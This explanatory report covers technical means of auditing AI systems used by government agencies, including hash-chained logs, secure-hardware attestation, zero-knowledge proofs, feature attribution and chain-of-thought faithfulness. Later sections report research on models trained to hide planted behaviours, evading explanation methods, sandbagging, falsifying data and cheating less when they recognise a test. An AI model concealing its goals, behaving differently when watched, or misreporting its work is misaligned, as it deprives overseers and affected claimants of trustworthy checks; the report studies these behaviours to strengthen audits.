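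A hash of the weights won't reveal changes to other parts of the system. For a risk model, the hash should also cover the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs, and for a language model, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each next word. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes all of these in the configuration that a supplier would have to fix in advance.

Even if the right file is on the server, the agency may be running a different one. One way to detect this is to record a fingerprint of the computation while the model runs. *TOPLOC* does this for language models, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes. In tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But as Song points out, anyone checking such a fingerprint needs the model's weights and the full prompt. An auditor can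 get both if the agency runs an openly available model, but usually not if it rents a closed one.

A tamper-evident log protects the records of what ran. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The agency could recompute the whole chain, so it must regularly give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an inspector general. After that, the agency can't alter or remove earlier entries without detection. Such a log is cheap to run, but it doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

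### Secure hardware

A model's hash in an agency's log is only the agency's own statement about what it ran. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran on particular hardware. It uses a "trusted execution environment", an isolated part of a processor. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that code inside it is protected from the operating system and even from the hardware's owner. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that nobody should be able to extract. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

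*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype audit that runs on such hardware. The supplier and the auditor each send encrypted files to the secure environment, so the auditor never sees the model and the supplier never sees the test questions. The environment runs the tests and signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, test code and test data. This record goes into a public log. When people later use the model, the environment checks that its hash matches the audited one and signs each reply together with the audit result. This lets a user verify that a reply came from the audited model without seeing its weights.

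The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The secure version therefore cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 instead of 48, but that is the cost of the unprotected processor relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five. The protected GPUs available in mid-2025 could not run one model securely across several chips, which limited model size.

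The team also had to compress the model to fit it into the secure environment. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a GPU. Their protocol lets a supplier deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, with a signed record showing that the compressed model was made from the full one. This record doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so an agency should have the version it will use audited.

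Users must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the agency or supplier. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on this kind of hardware. They suggest running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which result to trust. But each extra manufacturer adds to the risk of a leak, since a successful attack on any one of the chips could expose the model.

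### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurer could use one for a secret model that decides claims. The insurer first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one model without revealing the model. It can then prove to an auditor that the committed model reaches a certain accuracy on the auditor's test cases. Later, it can prove to each customer that the same model produced that customer's result. The auditor and customers have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the insurer or a chip manufacturer.

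*FairZK* (2025) proves fairness in the same way for logistic regressions and deep neural networks, using only a model's parameters and some aggregate information about its inputs. Its proofs are 3.1 to 1,789 times faster to produce than earlier ones, depending on the size of the model and the dataset.

A valid proof can still give a misleading picture of a model. Luck and colleagues show that a supplier could obtain a certificate of over 99 per cent accuracy for a model that gets less than 30 per cent of new cases right, even when those cases come from the same population as the test cases. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is to use test data independent of both the model and its training data. An auditor can do this by drawing new cases after the supplier has committed to a model and not reusing cases the supplier has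 seen.

Proving that a model produced a particular output usually takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof must account for every step of the calculation. *ZKTorch* (July 2025) took about ten minutes to prove a run of GPT-2, an early language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed zkLLM, an older system that runs on GPUs, with a model about 60 times as large as GPT-2. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) presented a system that handles 32 billion parameters on a single GPU. The largest model so far was used in tests of Anthropic's FlashProve. *Maverick* (2026) compares FlashProve's speed with that of its own, different method.

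| System | Model's parameters | Time to produce a proof | Proving time relative to running the model | Weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* | 117 million | 599 seconds, on ordinary processors | Not given | Yes |
| zkLLM, timed by *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | 7 billion | 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 341 times | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | No |
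| FlashProve, as cited by *Maverick* | 400.7 billion | 58.8 seconds for one new token after 1,024 | 71 to 93 times, according to Song | Yes |

The times are not directly comparable, because the tests used different hardware and FlashProve by default proves only one new token at a time, while Sable proves a whole reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve can process 24 requests together, which works out to about nine seconds per proof.

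Sable would already be affordable for some government uses. Suppose DWP ran a language model of this size on each of the 1.4 million advances it pays in a year, with 4,096 tokens per case. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the proofs would cost about $90,000 a year, occupy about four GPUs and take up nearly 200 terabytes. But each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them, so Sable suits only openly available models. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and its proofs are much smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes each.

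Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary versions can give slightly different results on different hardware. Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. The effect on finished answers may be smaller, since the whole-number versions of two related models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics. An agency that wants these proofs must use the whole-number version for real decisions and should have that version audited.

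Checking only a sample of the calculation takes much less computing time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits a whole run to a tree of hashes, then reveals selected parts for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves selected layers and has been used on a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. An auditor who checks 20 parts at random is almost certain to notice if half the calculation is wrong, but has only an 18 per cent chance of noticing if 1 per cent is wrong. Sampling is therefore better at detecting that a supplier has replaced the whole model than at detecting a small change.

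Developers can also prove facts about how they trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this for models with up to 13 billion parameters. It takes 130.6 seconds to produce a proof and under half a second to check it. Committing to the weights of the largest model takes about another half hour.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulation does not support zero-knowledge proofs, so agencies would probably have to ask for them in contracts. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that proofs of what ran can reveal tampering by insiders, which gives suppliers their own reason to agree. The workshop's page also quotes Anthropic's public commitment to develop a prototype of "provable inference".

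### Tying decisions to an audit

Suppose a benefits agency makes 50,000 decisions a year and uses a model to choose which claims officials should review. It could connect those decisions to an audit as follows:

1. The agency puts the model, its threshold and the code that prepares the inputs into one package. It computes the package's hash, which begins with 4f9a, and gives it to the inspector general.
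2. The auditor then chooses test cases that the agency has not seen.
3. The auditor tests the package on secure hardware, which signs a report linking hash 4f9a to the tests and the result.
4. When the agency uses the package, secure hardware signs a record of each case with the package's hash, a hash of the inputs, the score and the time. The official's decision goes into the same log.
5. Every evening the agency sends the log's latest hash to the inspector general.
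6. Each decision letter includes the number of its record, so that a claimant or tribunal can ask to see it.

| What the auditor compares | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Package hash in the record and the audit report | The audited package produced the score | Whether the package works as well for new claimants as it did in the tests |
| Input hash and stored inputs | Nobody changed the inputs after the model scored the case | Whether the inputs were true |
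| Log and the inspector general's hashes | Nobody has altered or removed a record since the agency sent that day's hash | Whether every decision has a record |
| Score in the record and decision in the letter | Whether the official followed the model | Why the official did so |

A claimant could lose her benefit because a late report from her employer made it look as though she was still earning £900 a month. Every hash would match, because the audited model correctly processed a false figure. The record would help her appeal by proving which figure the agency used, but she would still have to show that the figure was wrong. Robodebt could also have passed all these checks. A model that behaves differently when tested could pass them too, because its hash would be the same in the test and in use.

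To look for decisions taken outside the system, the auditor should start from the agency's payment records rather than its AI log. If the auditor picks 300 of the year's 50,000 decisions at random and all have a valid AI record, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the total lack one. That could still be 500 people. This check would also miss anyone whom staff discouraged from claiming, because that person may not appear in the payment records either.

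Retraining the model or moving the threshold would change the package's hash. The new hash would appear in every later record, so a claimant or tribunal could see that the audit covered an earlier version. The agency would then have to arrange a new audit or go back to package 4f9a. Waiting for the audit could delay an urgent correction, so the agency might agree in advance on a short period for using a corrected version while the auditor tests it.

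The agency could do without secure hardware if it gave the auditor a copy of the package. A typical risk model is small enough for the auditor to rerun all 50,000 logged cases on an ordinary computer and compare the scores. The auditor would still need to check a sample of records against the letters that people received, because without secure hardware the agency could falsify the log.

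## Can explanations show why a system decided as it did?

A complete log can show a tribunal which model scored a claim, which figures it used and what score it produced, but not why those figures led to that score or whether they were a good enough reason to stop someone's benefit.

### Grounds and causes

In most democracies, administrative law requires public bodies to give the people affected reasons for important decisions, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out. Without reasons, people have little to contest. The EU's general data protection law also provides for a "right to explanation", although lawyers dispute how far it goes. Müller argues that someone who asks why a computer turned them down wants a justification, not only an account of what caused the result.

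Suppose a claimant's letter could contain either of these sentences:

- "We have stopped your payments because you have savings of £20,000 and the limit is £16,000."
- "Our model gave you a score of 60, and 30 of those points came from your change of address."

Both explanations could be true of the same claimant. The first gives a ground for the decision, so she can reply that the money belongs to her mother or that the law disregards this kind of saving. The second describes what changed a score. She can check whether the department has her address right, but she can't argue about how a rule applies to her, because no rule makes moving house a reason to lose a benefit.

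Müller expects officials who use AI to be able to explain the decisions they make with its help, but he doesn't expect the AI to justify itself. By that standard, an official who receives a score of 60 can give a proper reason for stopping the payments without understanding the model, provided they checked the claimant's bank statements and found the savings rather than relying on the score alone.

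People are not very good at explaining their own decisions, so some philosophers see a double standard in expecting AI systems to explain theirs. But a tribunal can compare an official's stated ground with the evidence, whatever the official's real motive was.

Auditors also need to know what caused a decision. An official at the Dutch student finance agency could cite what a home visit had found, and that reason might be sound, even though the agency's method of choosing whom to visit disproportionately selected students with a migration background. To detect this kind of problem, an auditor has to find out which inputs affected the scores.

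### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. One popular version, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

Let n be the number of inputs, and v(S) the score when the model has only the inputs in a set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

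The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the amount by which the score rises when input i joins the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are added one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise from adding i over all possible orders.

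Suppose a fraud model has two inputs, a recent change of address (A) and an irregular income (B). An applicant would score 10 with neither input, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both.

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 points and B receives 20. The total of 50 is the difference between the applicant's score of 60 and the starting score of 10.

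The applicant learns that both inputs raised her score and that the change of address counted for more, so she might check that record first. But she can't work out from these figures how much a correction would lower her score. If the department had recorded the move by mistake, correcting it would lower her score by 40 points, to 20. Correcting her income instead would lower it by 30 points, to 30. If the department investigates everyone who scores above 25, she would avoid an investigation by having the address corrected. If she subtracted each Shapley value from 60 instead, she would wrongly conclude that neither correction was enough.

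The mismatch arises because 20 of the points depend on having both inputs. The Shapley formula assigns 10 of those points to each input, but removing either input removes all 20.

The applicant also can't tell what "without" an input means. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP substitutes values from a comparison group, which the agency chooses. If everyone in that group had also moved recently, SHAP would give the change of address no points, even though the model and the applicant had not changed. These figures also don't show whether an agency may lawfully count a recent move against someone.

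### Attributions that do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem extends beyond a few awkward cases for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate part for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's part. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

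Suppose a fraud score depends only on monthly income, and both the average score and an applicant's score are 40. Completeness requires the attribution for her income to equal her score minus the average, which is 40 − 40 = 0. Yet an extra £50 a month might raise her score to 70, lower it to 10, or make no difference. The attribution is zero in all three cases, so she can't tell from it whether her income matters or which way to change it.

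For the general result, imagine a user who applies some rule to the attributions to decide whether an input matters. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting an input that matters, and specificity is its chance of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to judging whether raising an input would raise or lower the score.

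The proof applies only to models flexible enough to bend in different places, such as neural networks, and not to linear models, for which most attribution methods work. It also concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be useful for the models people build. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions for 20 cases with what happened when they varied one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, which look only at small changes around the case, sometimes did better on tables of data but were no better than guessing on images.

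People have relied on these figures in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results for patient survival.

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. In the example above, the department could correct the applicant's address, run the model again and tell her that her score falls from 60 to 20. This takes one extra query and no access to the model's internals. An agency could do it for anyone who appeals, if it has kept the version of the model that scored them.

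### Methods that disagree

Removing one input at a time from the applicant's full record gives A 40 points and B 30. Adding each input alone to an empty record gives A 20 and B 10. Shapley values give 30 and 20. All three calculations are correct, and with only two inputs they always rank the inputs the same way. With three or more, their rankings can differ. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared widely used attribution methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

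A developer looking for faults in their own model can try several explanation methods and investigate any odd results. Disagreement between methods is a bigger problem when the agency and the claimant are opponents. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that after-the-fact explanations fail in such disputes, because the side that owns the model also chooses the method and its settings. There is usually no true attribution to compare the result with, so the claimant can't show that the agency chose wrongly. An agency worried about a discrimination case could try five methods and publish the one that gives the least weight to postcode.

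A dishonest developer could go further and design a model to mislead these methods. SHAP and LIME, another common method, test a model on artificial variations of a real case. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that classified real defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless input when it detected an artificial case. LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless input, though the trick worked less reliably on SHAP.

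A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance and letting an auditor repeat the calculation. That would stop an agency from choosing whichever explanation suits it, but it wouldn't make SHAP better at predicting what a correction would do.

### Should agencies use only models that people can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black-box models. If an explanation matched a black-box model in every case, the explanation could replace it. A simpler explanation that doesn't always match the model must be wrong for some people, and it is hard to tell which ones.

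Suppose the fraud model simply added 20 points for a change of address and 10 for an irregular income to a starting score of 10. Someone with both would score 40. The three ways of counting would give the same answer, and a claimant could calculate her own score by hand. But if people with both characteristics are a much higher risk, the simple model would score them too low. Developers can add a separate 20 points for having both, but that makes the formula longer.

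Rudin disputes that legible models are usually much less accurate than black boxes. She argues that a carefully built legible model often does about as well on tables of meaningful facts, such as income and household size. Much benefits data takes that form, but photographs and free text don't, and legible models do much worse on those. Even a one-percentage-point loss in accuracy would mean 500 more mistakes a year for an agency that makes 50,000 decisions. The agency can measure the loss by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same new cases. It should have to publish the comparison before it claims to need a black box.

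A legible model can still be unfair, as Amsterdam's Smart Check was. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months in a row. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it could exclude women on maternity leave. Unlike a black box, it allows a woman it excludes, or her lawyer, to find the six-month limit and argue that it discriminates.

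### What a chain of thought leaves out

Large language models, which some agencies use to summarise case files, are far too complex to read in this way. Many write a chain of thought before they answer, and an official might take these steps as the model's reasons.

A model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer because much of the computation is never written out. To produce each word, the model passes long lists of numbers through its layers, and information in those numbers can affect the answer without appearing in the text. Training often rewards the model for reaching the right answer, whether or not the text mentions everything that influenced it. The answer may also be effectively determined before the model starts writing, in which case the text is a rationalisation.

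In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's own opinion and information that the model should not have had. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily a more honest one.

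Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those cases, the share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

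Newer models may therefore do better than those of early 2025, but the figures are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer in only 53.9 per cent of the cases where it changed theirs. Young also cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An auditor who tested only harmful hints would have thought the model's explanations almost complete.

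Officials often see only the final answer, not the chain of thought behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer.

| | Hint appears in the final answer | Hint missing from the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint appears in the chain of thought | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Hint missing from the chain of thought | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the chain of thought contained evidence that the final answer left out. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A milder explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. The comparison also relied on keywords, and a chain of thought can mention a hint without stating that the hint decided the answer. Either way, agencies that can obtain full chains of thought should keep them. The US government's draft contract clause called for only a summary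 from suppliers.

An auditor can adapt the experiment to casework. Suppose they take 1,000 benefit files, add a note to each that an earlier caseworker suspected fraud, and run every file with and without the note. They should run each version several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the note changes 50 recommendations and the model acknowledges it in 20 of those cases, officials reading the other 30 explanations would find no sign of it. The test needs only black-box access, and it measures the note's effect without relying on the model's explanations.

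An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to an auditor. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can remain highly informative for monitoring. If a model writes that it will ignore a document, for instance, the auditor should investigate. But finding no such sentence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Developers publish too little for agencies to compare models on this point. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from November 2026, reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't include them systematically in its safety framework reports. A full set would include tests with hints, tests that alter or remove steps to see whether the answer changes, and tests that paraphrase the text in case its exact wording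 carries a hidden code. Outsiders can run some of these tests, as Mayne and colleagues did on 18 leading models.

The newest models may also write down less of the reasoning that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

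### Translating a model's internal activity

If the written text is incomplete, an auditor with white-box access can examine the model's internal numbers, called activations. One established tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits them into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, and many of them concern things like grammar.

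One remedy is to average the activations over a whole reply before looking for features. In one example, a small model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary tool mostly found features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version found features for wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging also loses detail. When a judge had to use a reply's features to pick it out from among ten, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the ordinary tool and 74 per cent with the averaged one.

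In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

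‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description that contains more of the information in the activation should allow a closer match.

The tool can suggest causes that the model's own text leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a calculator program that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the program and then relied on its own figure, and a separate technique supported this account. A benefits office would want to know if a model's reply appeared to come from an official database but didn't.

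The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

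But many of the statements in these descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the text that Claude had been reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, reports that they found 64 per cent of statements about the text's general theme plausible, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. The developers therefore look for themes that recur over several words and try to confirm them by other methods. Nobody can calculate such rates for statements about the model's reasoning, because there is no equivalent text to compare them with.

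The outside test also showed that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Before the main training, both copies learn from example descriptions written by Claude. The testers trained one version on ordinary examples and another on examples they had told Claude to make false. The two versions ended up accounting for 70 and 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet 99.3 per cent of the second version's statements were implausible. Both may have reconstructed the activations well because they usually named the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to recover most of the numbers. Even in the ordinary version, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training. The testers used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, so larger versions may do better.

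The tool is also expensive to run. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. At 300 words per activation and one activation per word, a 4,000-word case file would produce 1.2 million words of description. An auditor could afford to run the tool on a few disputed cases, but not on every case an agency handles.

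Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer these models completely, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect activations directly is more urgent because models may come to write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic has released versions of its translation tool for several openly available models, and an agency using one of those models could run the tool itself. An agency that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier to run the tool and report the results.

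## Can an audit find behaviour that a model hides?

Tools that read a model's internal activity can suggest why it gave a particular answer. Hidden behaviours, which a model does not show or report when tested directly, are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

Suppose a ministry uses a language model to summarise contract bids. The model could describe one company's bids slightly more favourably than the rest, and each summary would still look reasonable on its own. A model that helps officials draft policy could favour a political faction or a foreign state. Another could follow its constraints in every ordinary case but break them in rare conditions that no tester tried.

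### Planted or accidental

A supplier, a dishonest employee or an intruder could deliberately put such a tendency into a model, and training can also produce one that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the two cases separately, and a government buyer has reason to do the same. Someone who plants a behaviour needs access to the model or its training and usually has something to gain, so investigators can look for a person and a motive. But that person may also have designed the behaviour to survive the usual tests. If the tendency is accidental, there is no culprit to find, but nobody has tried to disguise it either.

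The agency can also introduce bias itself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's "values" as coming both from the company that trains the model and from the owner who writes its instructions and sets its permissions. If a ministry's instructions favoured the minister's party, an audit of the supplier's model alone would miss that bias.

### Auditing games

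Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour. One team trains a model with a known secret, and other teams try to discover it. The organisers can then check the auditors' answers, unlike in a real audit, where nobody knows the right answer.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring system that guided its training, and they had also trained it not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which failed, had only black-box access, so it could query the model but not see its weights or training data. A single failure is weak evidence about black-box access in general, and the game can't show whether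 the weights or the data helped the other teams more. In another 2025 game, however, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

Such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the secret can't play again. AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start over as often as the researchers like.

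### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained each into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, making 56 models. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others would worry a government more, including subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and criticising AI regulation when specific laws come up.

The four versions differ in their training. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to admit the behaviour, using a more effective method on one version in each pair.

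The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
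| Chat, plus batches of unfinished text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any of these three methods with one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
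| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote the batches, each with up to 100 varied prompts. The method of prompting made little difference unless it involved generating many different prompts.

None of the three best tools reads the model's internals. Tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest quarter of the models, but lowered it slightly on models with the more effective training against admitting their behaviour. This is consistent with the result from Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams also had the training data, which the agent did not have.

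Results depended heavily on how the models had learned the hidden behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest quarter of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. With its best tool, it found the behaviour in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate with that tool was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. An auditor who had tried the tool only on the document-trained models would greatly overestimate how often it works.

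The agent often failed even when it had good evidence. One model became far more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. Government auditors have an advantage because they can often list who would gain from a bias, such as the supplier, its rivals, political parties and foreign states. To test for favouritism towards company A, an auditor could have the model score 400 bids twice, once under A's name and once under a rival's. If the scores differed only at random, A's name would get the higher score in about half the pairs. A split at least as uneven as 230 to 170 would occur by chance only about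 one time in 300. But this test finds favouritism only towards companies on the list, and only in the conditions that the auditor tries.

### How realistic are planted secrets?

The researchers planted each behaviour with brief extra training. This tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, so these behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually over training. All the main results come from one base model, released in 2024, and more capable models might hide a behaviour better.

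The auditing agent also ran on a small model and had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. A stronger agent with a higher limit would probably find more.

The scoring was generous, however. A report that named ten possible loyalties, nine of them false, would be of little use to a minister. The agent's instructions also told it that each model had a planted behaviour, and all 56 did. AuditBench therefore can't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. A government agency needs to know this before it acts on an audit, since a false report of loyalty to a foreign state could end a contract.

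### Models that recognise a test

A model can mislead an auditor even if no one has planted a secret in it. It may detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it does in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Two of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute. Each model read transcripts of both kinds and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. Its score was how often it rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, against 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All of these models have since had successors. The scores show that models can recognise a test when asked, but not that they consider the question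 unprompted or act on the answer.

In their own reports, developers look for signs that a model is aware of being tested for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the outside evaluator Apollo Research. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

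Apollo's percentages are lower limits, since a chain of thought can leave things out, so Anthropic also looks at the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures and objects that the company does not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is sound, because a reader can't tell from the 43 per cent whether the model became more careful or more careless.

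*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. An auditor who announced the test would therefore have measured about a fifth as much cheating as one who didn't. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covers only one task, and its author calls the work tentative.

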